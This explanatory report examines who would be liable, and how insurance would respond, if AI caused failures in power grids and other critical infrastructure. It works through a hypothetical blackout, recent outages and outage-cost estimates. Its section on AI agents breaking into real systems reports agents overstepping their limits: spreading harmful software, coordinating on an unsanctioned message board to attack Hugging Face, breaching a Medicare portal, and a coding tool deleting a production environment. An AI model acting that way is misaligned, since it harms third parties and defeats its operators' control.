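# Liability for AI-caused failures in critical infrastructure, and what it would make operators, vendors and insurers do

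## What would liability for an AI failure in infrastructure mean?

Critical infrastructure is the systems whose failure quickly harms the public: power, water, fuel, transport, telecommunications, payments and hospitals. The companies and public bodies that run these systems have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in them. If an AI system blacks out a city or halts air traffic, many people lose money and some may be hurt. Liability is the legal duty to pay for such harm, and liability rules determine how much of the loss the victims bear and how much the firms behind the failure must pay.

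Many people hope that liability will prevent failures as well as compensate for them, because a firm that expects to pay for a failure has a reason to look for the fault beforehand. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls this possibly one of the strongest incentives for preventing AI harm. The idea is nearly untested for infrastructure, since no court seems to have decided a case about an AI failure there. Most of the evidence has to come from ordinary power cuts, software outages, wildfires, nuclear power and cyber insurance, and none of these is a perfect match.

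### Who is involved, and what the AI does

The operator is the company or public body that runs the infrastructure and uses the AI. It usually buys the AI from a vendor, the firm that sells the product or service. Often a separate firm, the model developer, trained the general AI model inside the product. Insurers may cover any of these parties. A failure may harm the operator's customers, who have a contract with it, and third parties, meaning anyone harmed who has no contract with the firm that caused the harm. A household may be the operator's customer but a third party in relation to the vendor.

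*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, describes utilities that build their own AI tools, buy products with AI built in, or install devices such as smart meters that run AI models themselves. Large utilities can test several products, but small ones mostly buy and often lack the bargaining power to get a product changed. A utility that cannot get a vendor to change its software probably cannot get the vendor to accept much liability either.

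The AI mostly gives advice. It forecasts demand, flags equipment that looks close to failure, or suggests what staff should do next. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes tools that give control-room staff real-time recommendations. In California, AI agents (programs that plan and carry out steps toward a goal) already do part of this work. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that they review more than 500 requests to take equipment out of service in under eight minutes each night, and that human reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro is an executive at the vendor and so has an interest in presenting the system favorably.

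AI that acts on equipment is rarer. Some industrial controllers now run small predictive models, for instance to balance loads, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. Stewart and colleagues also describe an AI system at the utility Entergy Louisiana that reads smart-meter data and automatically reroutes power around trouble. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages. Still, they describe utilities as cautious about full autonomy. CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop, and says that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings.

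Substation switching shows why operators might want an agent to act anyway. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a substation to a router. Each line, generator or load attaches to one of two internal bars, and moving one to the other bar changes how power flows through the network. With *N* attachments there are up to 2^*N* arrangements, so a substation with ten has up to 1,024, and a grid has many substations. The moves cost nothing and can relieve an overloaded line, but people struggle to search through so many options, so researchers train AI agents to do it on simulated grids. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) says the agents can do well there, but treats making their recommendations auditable as a separate, unsolved problem. Some designs add a check before the agent acts. Grid-Agent, a research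 system surveyed in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), tries out a fix in an isolated copy, has a second agent validate it, and can roll it back.

AI can also enter infrastructure through the code it writes. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), a presentation from a US national laboratory, lists coding by a locally run AI as a breakthrough for grid control rooms. A fault in such code could have no effect until a rare condition triggers it, and a routine update could spread it to many operators at once.

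Finally, an agent can reach a system from outside, even if the operator never bought an AI product. Axios reports a small case in Australia in which a man wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his agent allegedly broke into the gym's reservation software and took another customer's spot for him. A water utility attacked this way would probably have no contract with anyone responsible.

### The running example

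This report uses one hypothetical blackout as its test case. A grid operator licenses an AI agent that controls switching at substations. The vendor built the agent on another firm's model. The agent issues a wrong command that cuts 10 gigawatts of power to 8 million people for 12 hours. A hospital patient dies, a factory's equipment is damaged, and thousands of shops lose a day's sales but have no physical damage.

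A failure on this scale is realistic. In September 2011, the loss of one transmission line in Arizona led to a spreading outage that left 2.7 million customers without power, some for 12 hours, according to the US energy regulator and North America's grid-reliability body (FERC and NERC, 2012). About 7.8 gigawatts of demand was lost. Each customer is one meter, so at the usual estimate of two or three people per meter, the outage affected roughly 5 to 8 million people.

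FERC and NERC also stress that operators should run a grid so that it survives the loss of any single line, generator or transformer. One wrong command could black out 8 million people only if the grid was already running without that margin, or if the command disconnected several pieces of equipment at once. In a lawsuit, the vendor would argue that a properly run grid would have survived its agent's mistake, while the operator would argue that the mistake showed the agent was badly built.

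### What the victims would have to show

Nobody can sue the agent itself, because an AI system has no legal personality. Every claim has to name a company or a person. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* makes this point in its summary of a legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group that sets out how English law applies to new technology. The statement dates from July 2026 and binds no court. It will probably carry some weight all the same, since courts have widely cited the group's earlier ones, according to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

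A contract claim rests on a broken promise. The operator would point to what the vendor promised about the agent, and the vendor would point to any limits on liability in the contract. The taskforce expects firms in the AI supply chain to divide liability among themselves mainly by contract. A vendor can be left with liability it can't pass on if it has promised a lot to the operator and the model developer has promised little to the vendor. A&O Shearman calls such firms the "squeezed middle". The contract between operator and vendor gives the patient's family no claim, though, because they never signed it.

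They would more likely sue for negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. In English law, claimants have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that its conduct fell below the required standard, and that this failure caused a foreseeable loss. The family might argue that a careful operator would have tested the agent on a simulated grid first, and that the test would have exposed the fault. The claim fails if the operator took reasonable care, however large the harm.

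Gross negligence is an extreme failure of care. An example would be managers leaving the agent running with its alarms off after it had issued dangerous commands twice that month. The distinction matters because contracts or statutes often limit what operators owe for ordinary carelessness, and those limits often don't apply if gross negligence is proved.

Under strict liability, a defendant shown to have caused the harm must pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) explains that US courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, which are unusual and remain highly risky even when done carefully. It is doubtful that running an AI agent could count as one. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that under current law, courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they see AI as socially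 useful.

Product liability makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from products with a defective design, a manufacturing fault or inadequate warnings. Weil and colleagues class it as strict liability because the claimant must prove a defect but not carelessness. It fits software poorly. The UK statute generally covers AI only as part of a physical product such as a car, and it covers death, personal injury and damage to private property. An agent supplied as an online service would probably fall outside it, and so would damage to the factory's machines. European Union rules due in December 2026 are more favourable to people harmed by defective AI software.

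Under any of these headings, the three victims' legal positions differ. The patient's family can point to a death and the factory to broken equipment. The shops have only pure economic loss, which is lost money that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. Courts are much more reluctant to award compensation for it, and it may be a large part of the total loss in a blackout.

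Lawyers disagree about which firm should expect the claims. Weil and colleagues, writing about US law, think that when an AI system simply performs badly, liability will generally fall on its developers and providers. The UK taskforce thinks the maker of a narrow application may well owe victims a duty of care, but the developer of a general-purpose model probably will not if the use was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. On that view, the model developer in the running example would avoid liability, while the vendor and operator could still be liable.

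The firms involved can also blame one another. *Liability Allocation in Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Shaik, 2026) describes a robot arm that injured a worker at a German car plant. The robot's maker, the AI vendor, the firm that installed the system, the plant operator and a parts supplier all denied liability, each saying it had met its own specifications or followed somebody else's instructions. The insurer cited an exclusion for "autonomous decision-making errors". The story is better read as an illustration than as a documented case, but after a blackout, firms with much more at stake would have the same defences.

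Proof is another difficulty. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. According to the taskforce, though, English courts can draw inferences against a party whose failure to keep records helped create the uncertainty. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. It is less clear that a court would infer fault from a wrong switching command, because grids fail for many other reasons.

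### Two kinds of insurance

Some insurance pays for a firm's own damage and lost income. Liability insurance pays what the firm owes to others, and usually its legal costs as well. After the blackout, the factory might claim for its machines under its property policy, and its insurer might then sue the operator to get the money back. The operator would then claim on its liability insurance.

Only liability insurance transfers the risk of lawsuits from the operator to an insurer, and that transfer can make the operator either less careful or more careful. An insured firm has less reason to take care because somebody else bears the loss, which economists call moral hazard. But the insurer now has a reason to encourage care. Weil and colleagues compare this to car insurance, where insurers give advice and offer discounts to safe drivers, and they expect that premiums tied to safety standards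 and certification could reward careful AI firms in the same way. They also see a problem that car insurers hardly face. If many products run on a handful of models, a defect in one model can cause many losses at once, and the insurer cannot count on premiums from customers without losses to cover everyone else's claims.

### The argument as a chain

Weil (2025) argues for relying on liability in *The Case for AI Liability*. Customers can switch to a competitor if an AI product harms them, but third parties cannot, so firms spend too little on protecting them. Making firms pay for the harm corrects this without requiring prior agreement on how dangerous AI is or which precautions are best. Weil prefers strict liability because he expects courts in negligence cases to ask only whether a firm followed established safety practices, and probably not whether it should have put such a system to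 that use at all.

Applied to infrastructure, the argument has four links:

1. The losses from an AI failure are large.
2. The law places those losses on the parties that could have prevented them.
3. These parties, or their insurers, then pay for verification: evidence from testing, audit, monitoring or mathematical proof that a system stays within stated limits.
4. Failures become rarer.

A hypothetical example shows how much the later links depend on the earlier ones. Suppose a blackout would cost its victims $1 billion, and testing that costs $2 million a year would lower the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.5%. The testing prevents $5 million of expected loss a year, so it is worthwhile for society. It is also worthwhile for an operator that would have to pay the full $1 billion. But if the law lets victims recover only a tenth of their losses, the testing saves the operator $500,000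 a year, and an operator motivated by liability alone would skip it, even though the benefit to society is unchanged.

The other links can fail too. A firm may be liable for all the damage even though no available test would have caught the fault, or it may buy a certificate that satisfies its insurer without making the agent any safer. The following sections therefore examine each link separately, starting with whether AI has caused such failures at all.

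## Has AI caused an infrastructure failure yet?

AI probably hasn't caused a large-scale infrastructure failure yet. As of early December 2026, no investigator appears to have traced a major failure of power, transport, payments or telecommunications to a command from an AI system or to AI-written code. There is good evidence that AI agents have broken into real computer systems, but the break-ins caused little disruption. A run of US outages in November 2026 was far more disruptive. Most of the causes known so far are ordinary, though AI may have contributed indirectly to one or two of the outages.

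AI could contribute to a failure in four ways:

1. AI issues the faulty command, as the agent does in the running example.
2. AI writes faulty code, which people then install.
3. AI prompts a hurried human change. A model finds security flaws in old software, and staff rush to install fixes that break something else.
4. AI attacks from outside.

The table grades the main cases. "Strong" means that the AI firm, an outside investigator or a government has confirmed what the AI did.

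| Event | How AI may have contributed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxi injury, October 2023 | Faulty command | Strong |
| Amazon Web Services interruption, December 2025 | Faulty command | Disputed |
| Australian Medicare portal breach, June 2026 | Attack from outside | Strong |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Attack from outside | Strong |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests, disclosed by September 2026 | Attack from outside | Strong |
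| Microsoft outage, November 2026 | No known role | Microsoft denies one |
| US ground stop, November 2026 | No known role | Officials ruled one out |
| JPMorgan Chase delays, November 2026 | Hurried change | Weak: unnamed sources |
| National Security Agency outage, November 2026 | Hurried change | Moderate: one named official |
| Apple and United Airlines outages, November 2026 | Hurried change | Very weak: general remarks by officials |

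### The ground stop of November 13

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide on the afternoon of Friday, November 13. Radar and radio had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 centers that direct high-altitude traffic. The halt lasted more than four hours, the longest since the attacks of September 11, 2001. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the FAA counted about 12,462 canceled flights but cautioned that the halt did not directly cause all of them. *L3Harris blames router ‘incompatibility’ in US ground stop* (Reuters, 2026) puts the wider disruption at more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers.

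People had reason to suspect AI because the FAA had extended a new AI system for flight planning and traffic management to the whole country three days earlier. Officials ruled out the system as a cause, according to Claims Journal's *When AI Leaves the Screen, the Stakes Change* (2026), and nothing published since then suggests otherwise.

On December 1, Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress the fullest explanation so far, reported in MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Technicians tried and failed to install a new router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on October 21. When they returned on November 13, the router still would not configure properly because the fiber optic line had a flaw, but a technician "forced it through". That set off a flood of messages that began on a backup copper line and spread across the network.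 The FAA has described roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than its older equipment could handle.

The firms still disagree about whose fault this was. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which it says years of testing had not revealed. It has asked a router manufacturer to change its software. HPE, which made the newly installed device, told Burke (2026, *L3Harris Technologies*) that the device worked as L3Harris had configured it, and that HPE is not that manufacturer. Cisco, which made the older routers, would not comment. On December 2 the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told the Senate that a configuration error and poor network monitoring by L3Harris had both contributed, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. He said the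 FAA's monitoring also needed to improve.

As far as anyone knows, AI did not cause the ground stop, but a court dealing with an AI failure would face a similar dispute. A detailed public explanation took 18 days, even though the fault was in conventional equipment, and the contractor and the manufacturer still contradict each other. In the running example, the AI vendor and the model developer would also be part of the dispute. The case also shows the risk of relying on a good track record. The government has said that 68 similar devices were installed without trouble, and Bedford told Congress that the design flaw appeared only when three separate elements coincided.

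### Microsoft, Apple and the banks

Microsoft's email service went down a day or two before the ground stop (accounts differ on the date). *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the outage lasted nearly a day and left 450 million users without access to their inboxes. Microsoft blamed two bugs, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months. According to *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), a bug, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity together overwhelmed servers during the recovery.

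Microsoft said the outage did not stem from "AI / agents". That probably rules out a faulty command from an AI system and may be meant to rule out AI-written code too, but it leaves open whether AI had prompted the change. The older bug was in a network fix that Microsoft began installing over the summer, and the company has not said what the fix was for (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

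The other companies have disclosed less. On November 16, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions, including some with other banks. The same day, United Airlines pilots lost access to several applications for about 30 minutes, which affected fewer than 150 flights. Apple's App Store and other services failed the next day after what the company called an internal update. None of these companies found signs of a cyberattack.

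This cluster of failures may not have been very unusual, so it may not need a common cause. Downdetector, a service that collects complaints about outages, received nearly 6 million US reports in the week to November 16, its highest weekly total in a year. But Walker also reports that the previous 30 days had only three major outages, compared with a typical five. These outage counts are small and exclude the failures of November 17, but they don't suggest that outages had become more common.

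### The explanation given to Congress

According to three unnamed people who spoke to *The Washington Sun*, Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) have privately told members of Congress that some of the outages did have a common cause (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Banks and agencies now use AI models to search their own systems for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. Because attackers have similar models, the organizations feel pressure to install fixes, or patches, immediately. The patches temporarily overwhelmed their systems.

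The first part of this explanation is well supported. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026) that detection of flaws had improved dramatically but correction had not sped up to match.

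It is much less certain that patches caused any particular outage. The best evidence concerns the NSA, whose internal network for classified information went down on November 17. In October, US authorities had warned of serious flaws, some found with AI's help, in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after that warning had left some systems, including the NSA's, unable to "come back up". Clayton was in a position to know, but he spoke on the day of the outage, no detailed findings have followed, and the NSA said the failure came during "scheduled routine maintenance", which doesn't sound like rushed patching. The public also would not have noticed the outage, so it is at best a borderline infrastructure failure.

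The evidence about the banks comes from the three unnamed people. JPMorgan Chase has publicly mentioned only a software bug, which a patch or some other change could have introduced. The explanation doesn't fit the ground stop, because the work in Arkansas was part of a long program to replace copper lines with fiber, and neither the FAA nor L3Harris has mentioned a security patch.

Some press coverage has gone well beyond this evidence. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a congressional official who said organizations were pushing through "more than the system was designed for". Even by that account, AI only found the flaws, and people decided how quickly to install the patches. Clayton told the House that the outages were separate events connected with maintenance and technical changes. In late November, Vasant Dhar, another professor at New York University,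 complained to ABC News that nobody had "fully explained anything". Since then, only the FAA's case has become much clearer.

### AI agents that broke into real systems

AI's role in several break-ins during 2026 is far less doubtful. In the best-documented case, an outside partner was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude models. The exercise involved a fictional company, and the instructions described an environment with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Hinton (2026) recounts in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* that one model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded harmful software to a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model then entered one company's live database. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines belonged to security firms that scan new uploads. The repository removed the software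 after about 90 minutes.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents, which were hard to find. Its first search missed one, and it then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An operator with poorer records might never learn that an agent had caused an incident.

Anthropic also recreated the conditions and ran the model again, which investigators of a power cut usually can't do. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. This makes it hard to call the original behavior a fluke, and a claimant could use such a test to prove causation. The test doesn't show how likely the behavior is in ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the simulations to provoke harmful actions and says it does not know how often similar conditions arise in practice.

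Even if the model's role were established, fault would still be open to dispute. The testing partner had run the models without the safeguards that come with released products, since these interfere with security tests. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with extra exercises in respecting boundaries. It released the version without them, which employees found "much more usable", and later called leaving them out a mistake. In tests, the released version had respected boundaries only slightly less than the other, a difference within the range Anthropic had seen before. A claimant would cite the decision as evidence of negligence, and Anthropic would defend it with the test results.

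In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during another cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

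The case closest to critical infrastructure is a breach in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the incident unacceptable but said its direct effects were minor.

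No essential service is known to have stopped in any of these cases, but they do show that AI agents can harm third parties. Intruders have caused power cuts before, so a similar break-in at a utility could do much more damage. But the incidents provide little evidence of how often an agent will make mistakes when an operator puts it in charge of equipment.

### Faulty commands and faulty code

The clearest example of a harmful AI command is a road accident. In San Francisco in October 2023, a hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet because its systems had not detected that she was underneath. According to Claims Journal, Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to federal regulators, who discovered it in video they had requested. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty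 and later a $500,000 criminal fine. Without the video, the regulators might not have learned what the vehicle did. If the expert Wilden quoted is right, most utilities may have no comparable record of their AI systems.

The nearest case in digital infrastructure is a dispute about an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider that many other companies depend on. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that an AWS system had been down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes. The tool had reportedly deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that somebody had set the access controls wrongly and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. It also said the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region.

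The two accounts are partly compatible, since the tool may have issued the destructive command and the engineers may have given it too much access. A vendor in the running example would probably argue, as Amazon did, that the operator should never have let the agent take such an action without approval. Amazon was both the vendor and the operator, so it had nobody else to sue.

No public evidence ties AI-written code to an infrastructure failure. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested that AI systems that write and change code might have contributed to the November outages. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were a decades-old kind of cascading failure and had "nothing to do with shipping code with AI". She may well be right, but outsiders can't check, because the companies have not published the code or said who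 or what wrote it. The scale of the damage doesn't show whether AI was involved either. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in July 2024, and a software bug contributed to the North American blackout of 2003, long before AI coding tools existed.

### Why hurried fixes are hard to blame on an AI firm

Suppose the running example began instead with an AI model finding a serious flaw in the software that controls substations. The software's maker releases a patch, the grid operator installs it everywhere overnight, and the controllers fail to restart. The same 8 million people lose power, and the patient's family sues the developer of the model that found the flaw.

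The family would struggle to hold the developer liable, mainly because the model found a real flaw, so they can't point to a wrong answer or a dangerous command. Other people then made the decisions that led to the blackout. The software's maker wrote the patch, and the operator chose to install it on every substation at once. A court could well treat those decisions as the cause. If several firms' models could have found the same flaw, the developer can also argue that somebody else, possibly an attacker, would soon have found it.

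The family's best argument is probably that AI developers created the rush to patch by releasing models that make hacking easier. After November 2026, developers can hardly claim that nobody foresaw hurried patching. But the argument would make a developer liable because somebody else botched a precaution against an attack that never came. If it succeeded, it could also discourage developers from helping to find flaws, which most people want them to do.

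In the other three patterns, a claimant has more evidence and could at least point to something the AI did wrong, although the claim could still fail. A faulty command comes from a particular product that a vendor sold for issuing such commands. Faulty code has a supplier and usually a record of changes, even if the supplier is reluctant to hand that record over. After an attack by an AI agent, investigators may be able to trace the intrusion to the firm that was running the agent.

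After a hurried fix, the family would have a better chance suing the operator, though that claim would also be hard to win. If the operator had waited and an attacker had used the flaw, victims would have accused it of waiting too long, so a court might accept that it made a reasonable choice under pressure. The family's case would be stronger if the operator could have tested the patch on a few substations first, since that would have taken little time and probably revealed the problem.

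## How large would the losses be?

The blackout in the running example would probably cost its victims between $1 billion and $2 billion, judging by ordinary power cuts. Other methods give estimates from about $400 million to $4 billion. The range is wide because researchers either ask customers about imaginary outages or feed assumptions into a model of the economy, since nobody adds up every victim's losses after a blackout, and the two approaches count different things.

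### Pricing a unit of lost electricity

Estimates of the losses from a power outage usually start with the value of lost load, which is what customers would pay to avoid losing a unit of electricity, or what losing it costs them. Economists multiply this value by the amount of electricity customers went without, in megawatt-hours (MWh). One MWh is about what 30 American homes use in a day.

Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024), which the consultancy wrote for the Texas grid operator, explains how researchers estimate such a value. Brattle described eight outages to each customer, varying the season, starting time, length and whether there was a warning. Businesses estimated what each outage would cost them. Households were asked whether they would pay a one-time fee for backup power during the outage. Brattle then offered a higher fee to households that had accepted a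 low one, and a lower fee to those that had refused a high one. From the answers, it calculated that an average household would pay $7.03 to avoid a one-hour outage, $11.72 to avoid a two-hour outage, and $1.38 more for each further hour, or about $25.50 for 12 hours.

People don't always do what they say they would do, and a manager who has never been through a 12-hour outage can only guess at its cost. Response rates were also low, at 1.2% for businesses and about 3% for households in areas with competing electricity suppliers. Brattle reweighted the answers to match the Texas population, but that doesn't remove the bias if the firms with the most to lose were the most likely to answer. Only 36 large businesses completed the survey, so Brattle added responses from a separate survey.

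The alternatives also have problems. Researchers can look at what customers spend on avoiding outages, for instance on generators. But where the power rarely fails, a generator may not be worth buying, so low spending doesn't prove that an outage would cost little. Dividing a region's economic output by its electricity use is quick, but may understate businesses' short-run losses. Researchers can also ask customers what a real outage cost them, but only after one has happened. Brattle reviewed 11 earlier studies and found that the results depended heavily on the method.

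Official values vary a lot too. In April 2025, US regulators let MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, raise its value of lost load from $3,500 to $10,000 per MWh (Cook, 2025, *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K*). Texas had adopted Brattle's analysis the previous August, with a value of $35,685, Utility Dive reported. The Texas value is for a one-hour outage, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Brattle's value for an eight-hour outage is $10,435.

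### What the running example would cost

Cutting 10 gigawatts for 12 hours deprives customers of 120,000 MWh. At an illustrative $10,000 per MWh, they lose $1.2 billion, or $150 for each of the 8 million people affected. MISO's old value would give $420 million. The Texas one-hour value would give $4.3 billion, but that overstates the loss from a 12-hour outage because the first hour costs more per MWh than later ones.

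The table uses Brattle's values to price a loss of 10 gigawatts for different lengths of time.

| Length of outage | Value per MWh | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $35,685 | $360 million |
| 2 hours | $21,326 | $430 million |
| 4 hours | $13,340 | $530 million |
| 8 hours | $10,435 | $830 million |
| 16 hours | $13,581 | $2.2 billion |

Even a one-hour outage costs a lot because interrupting work is itself expensive. Losses then grow slowly up to eight hours and more than double between eight and sixteen. A straight line between the last two rows puts a 12-hour outage at about $1.5 billion. Restoring power after four hours instead of twelve would save nearly $1 billion, so it is worth testing how fast operators can undo an agent's mistake as well as how often it makes one.

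These figures are imprecise. Brattle's 95% confidence interval for the one-hour value runs from about $25,000 to $53,000, and the interval doesn't account for customers misjudging their own losses.

Brattle found no substantive difference between what customers would lose in summer and in winter, although it asked about outages longer than eight hours only for winter. On a hot afternoon, the same 8 million people might use 13 gigawatts instead of 10, and multiplying by a fixed value per MWh would raise the estimate by 30%. If each customer's loss is about the same in any season, much of that increase isn't real. Extreme weather does make an outage more dangerous, as Winter Storm Uri did in Texas in 2021, and the value of lost load is a poor measure of deaths. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) reports that the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was linked to at least eight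 deaths, even in mild spring weather, as well as losses in the billions of euros.

Small businesses use only about 3% of the electricity in Texas but suffer about half of the loss, judging by Brattle's averages. Larger businesses bear most of the rest, and households only 2% to 4%. Brattle describes its values for small businesses as very large compared with those in other studies, so the true share of small businesses may be lower. Many of them, like the shops in the running example, would have pure economic loss that they would struggle to recover. Households would have little reason to sue, since each would lose only $25.

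### The blackout of 2003

The North American blackout of August 14, 2003, is a useful check on these numbers. It is also a good parallel to an AI failure, because a software fault disabled the alarms in a control room and nobody there noticed.

The fault was in the system that FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, used to monitor its part of the grid. The software had about four million lines of code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs what happened. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The server running it failed at 2:41. The system automatically moved everything, including the stalled program, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. By 3:08 technicians had restarted the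 main server and believed they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still frozen, but the technicians didn't check with the control room, where operators took the lack of alarms to mean the grid was fine.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency limits, and only the third was above its normal limit. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. A neighboring utility phoned about trouble on one of the lines, but a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the warning. Smaller lines in northern Ohio then began to fail, and another major line shut off just before 4:06. Within about six minutes, the failure had spread through the Northeast and into Ontario and split the grid into separate islands. About 50 million people lost power, some of them for four days.

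According to the task force, redirecting power would not have relieved the overload after the second line failed, so FirstEnergy would have had to deliberately cut off many customers around Cleveland. With working alarms, the operators might have seen this in time to prevent the much larger blackout that followed.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organizations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. The utility FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall near its power lines. Its alarm program had failed before, and it had no second alarm to warn that the first had stopped. An AI vendor could make a similar argument against an operator today.

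Estimates of the cost vary by more than a factor of two. The task force gives a range of $4 billion to $10 billion for the United States alone. ELCON's *The Economic Impacts of the August 2003 Blackout* (2004), a paper from a group of large electricity users, compares several estimates:

- ICF Consulting put the cost at $7 billion to $10 billion, using costs per unit of electricity from the 1977 New York blackout.
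- Anderson Economic Group put it at $4.5 billion to $8.2 billion, only five days after the event. At the midpoint of $6.4 billion, about two-thirds was income that workers and investors lost. Spoiled or lost goods came to less than $1 billion.
- The US Department of Energy put it at about $6 billion, the figure that the press quoted most.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association had more direct evidence from a survey of its members after the blackout. It estimated that plants stayed shut for an average of 36 hours and that 12,300 manufacturers lost an average of nearly $88,000 each, or $1.08 billion in all. Those losses were in one sector of one state, so a national total in the billions is plausible.

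Dividing the task force's range by 50 million people gives $80 to $200 per person. Adjusted for inflation, that would be roughly $1.1 billion to $2.9 billion for the 8 million people in the example. The lower half of this range is more plausible because many people in 2003 were without power for longer than 12 hours. It also roughly matches the estimate from the Texas survey.

### Losses outside the blackout area

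Suppose a carmaker in another state keeps its power but runs out of parts because its supplier lost power. A survey of customers in the blackout area would miss the carmaker's loss. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory that studies outage costs, says little is known about such indirect losses when an outage is long and widespread. Its public calculator now draws on 15 surveys covering 30 utility territories, according to *ICE Calculator Version 2.0 and 2.2 Comparison*. But T&D World's *Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory Help Utilities Understand Power Outage Costs* (2025) describes it as a tool for localized outages of up to 24 hours. The blackout in the running example is short enough, but it affects 8 million people, so it is hardly local. For larger events, the laboratory has developed a hybrid method that uses customers' survey answers to calibrate a model of the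 regional economy.

The best-known estimate that includes indirect losses is *Business Blackout* (2015), produced by the insurance market Lloyd's of London with the University of Cambridge. It describes a fictional attack in which hackers damage 50 generators in the northeastern United States, cutting power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC. Power returns to about half of the affected area within three days, but some places wait up to two weeks.

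The Cambridge researchers estimated that in the mildest version, customers would go without 7.2 million MWh of electricity. They valued this sector by sector, which gave direct losses of $60.9 billion. To estimate the effect on the national economy, they assumed that exports from the affected area would stop during the outage, and that consumption and labor productivity there would halve. With 29.5% of Americans affected for the equivalent of 3.78 full days, national consumption would fall by 0.61% over a quarter. They also assumed a 5% fall in confidence. Using these shocks in a commercial model of the economy, they estimated $243 billion of lost output over five years. In the most severe version, with 100 generators damaged and a four-week outage, the loss was $1,024 billion.

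Estimates of lost output based on direct losses depend heavily on the assumptions. Outage time and direct losses were each 3.7 times as high in the severe version as in the mild one, but lost output was 4.2 times as high. This may be partly because the assumed fall in confidence was also four times as large, at 20%, a figure that is hard to check against any real blackout.

Lloyd's estimate of direct losses comes to about $8,500 per MWh, close to the $10,000 in the running example. Its estimate of lost output comes to about $34,000 per MWh, which would raise the loss in the running example to $4 billion. That is probably too high, because supply chains can absorb a 12-hour interruption much more easily than a two-week one.

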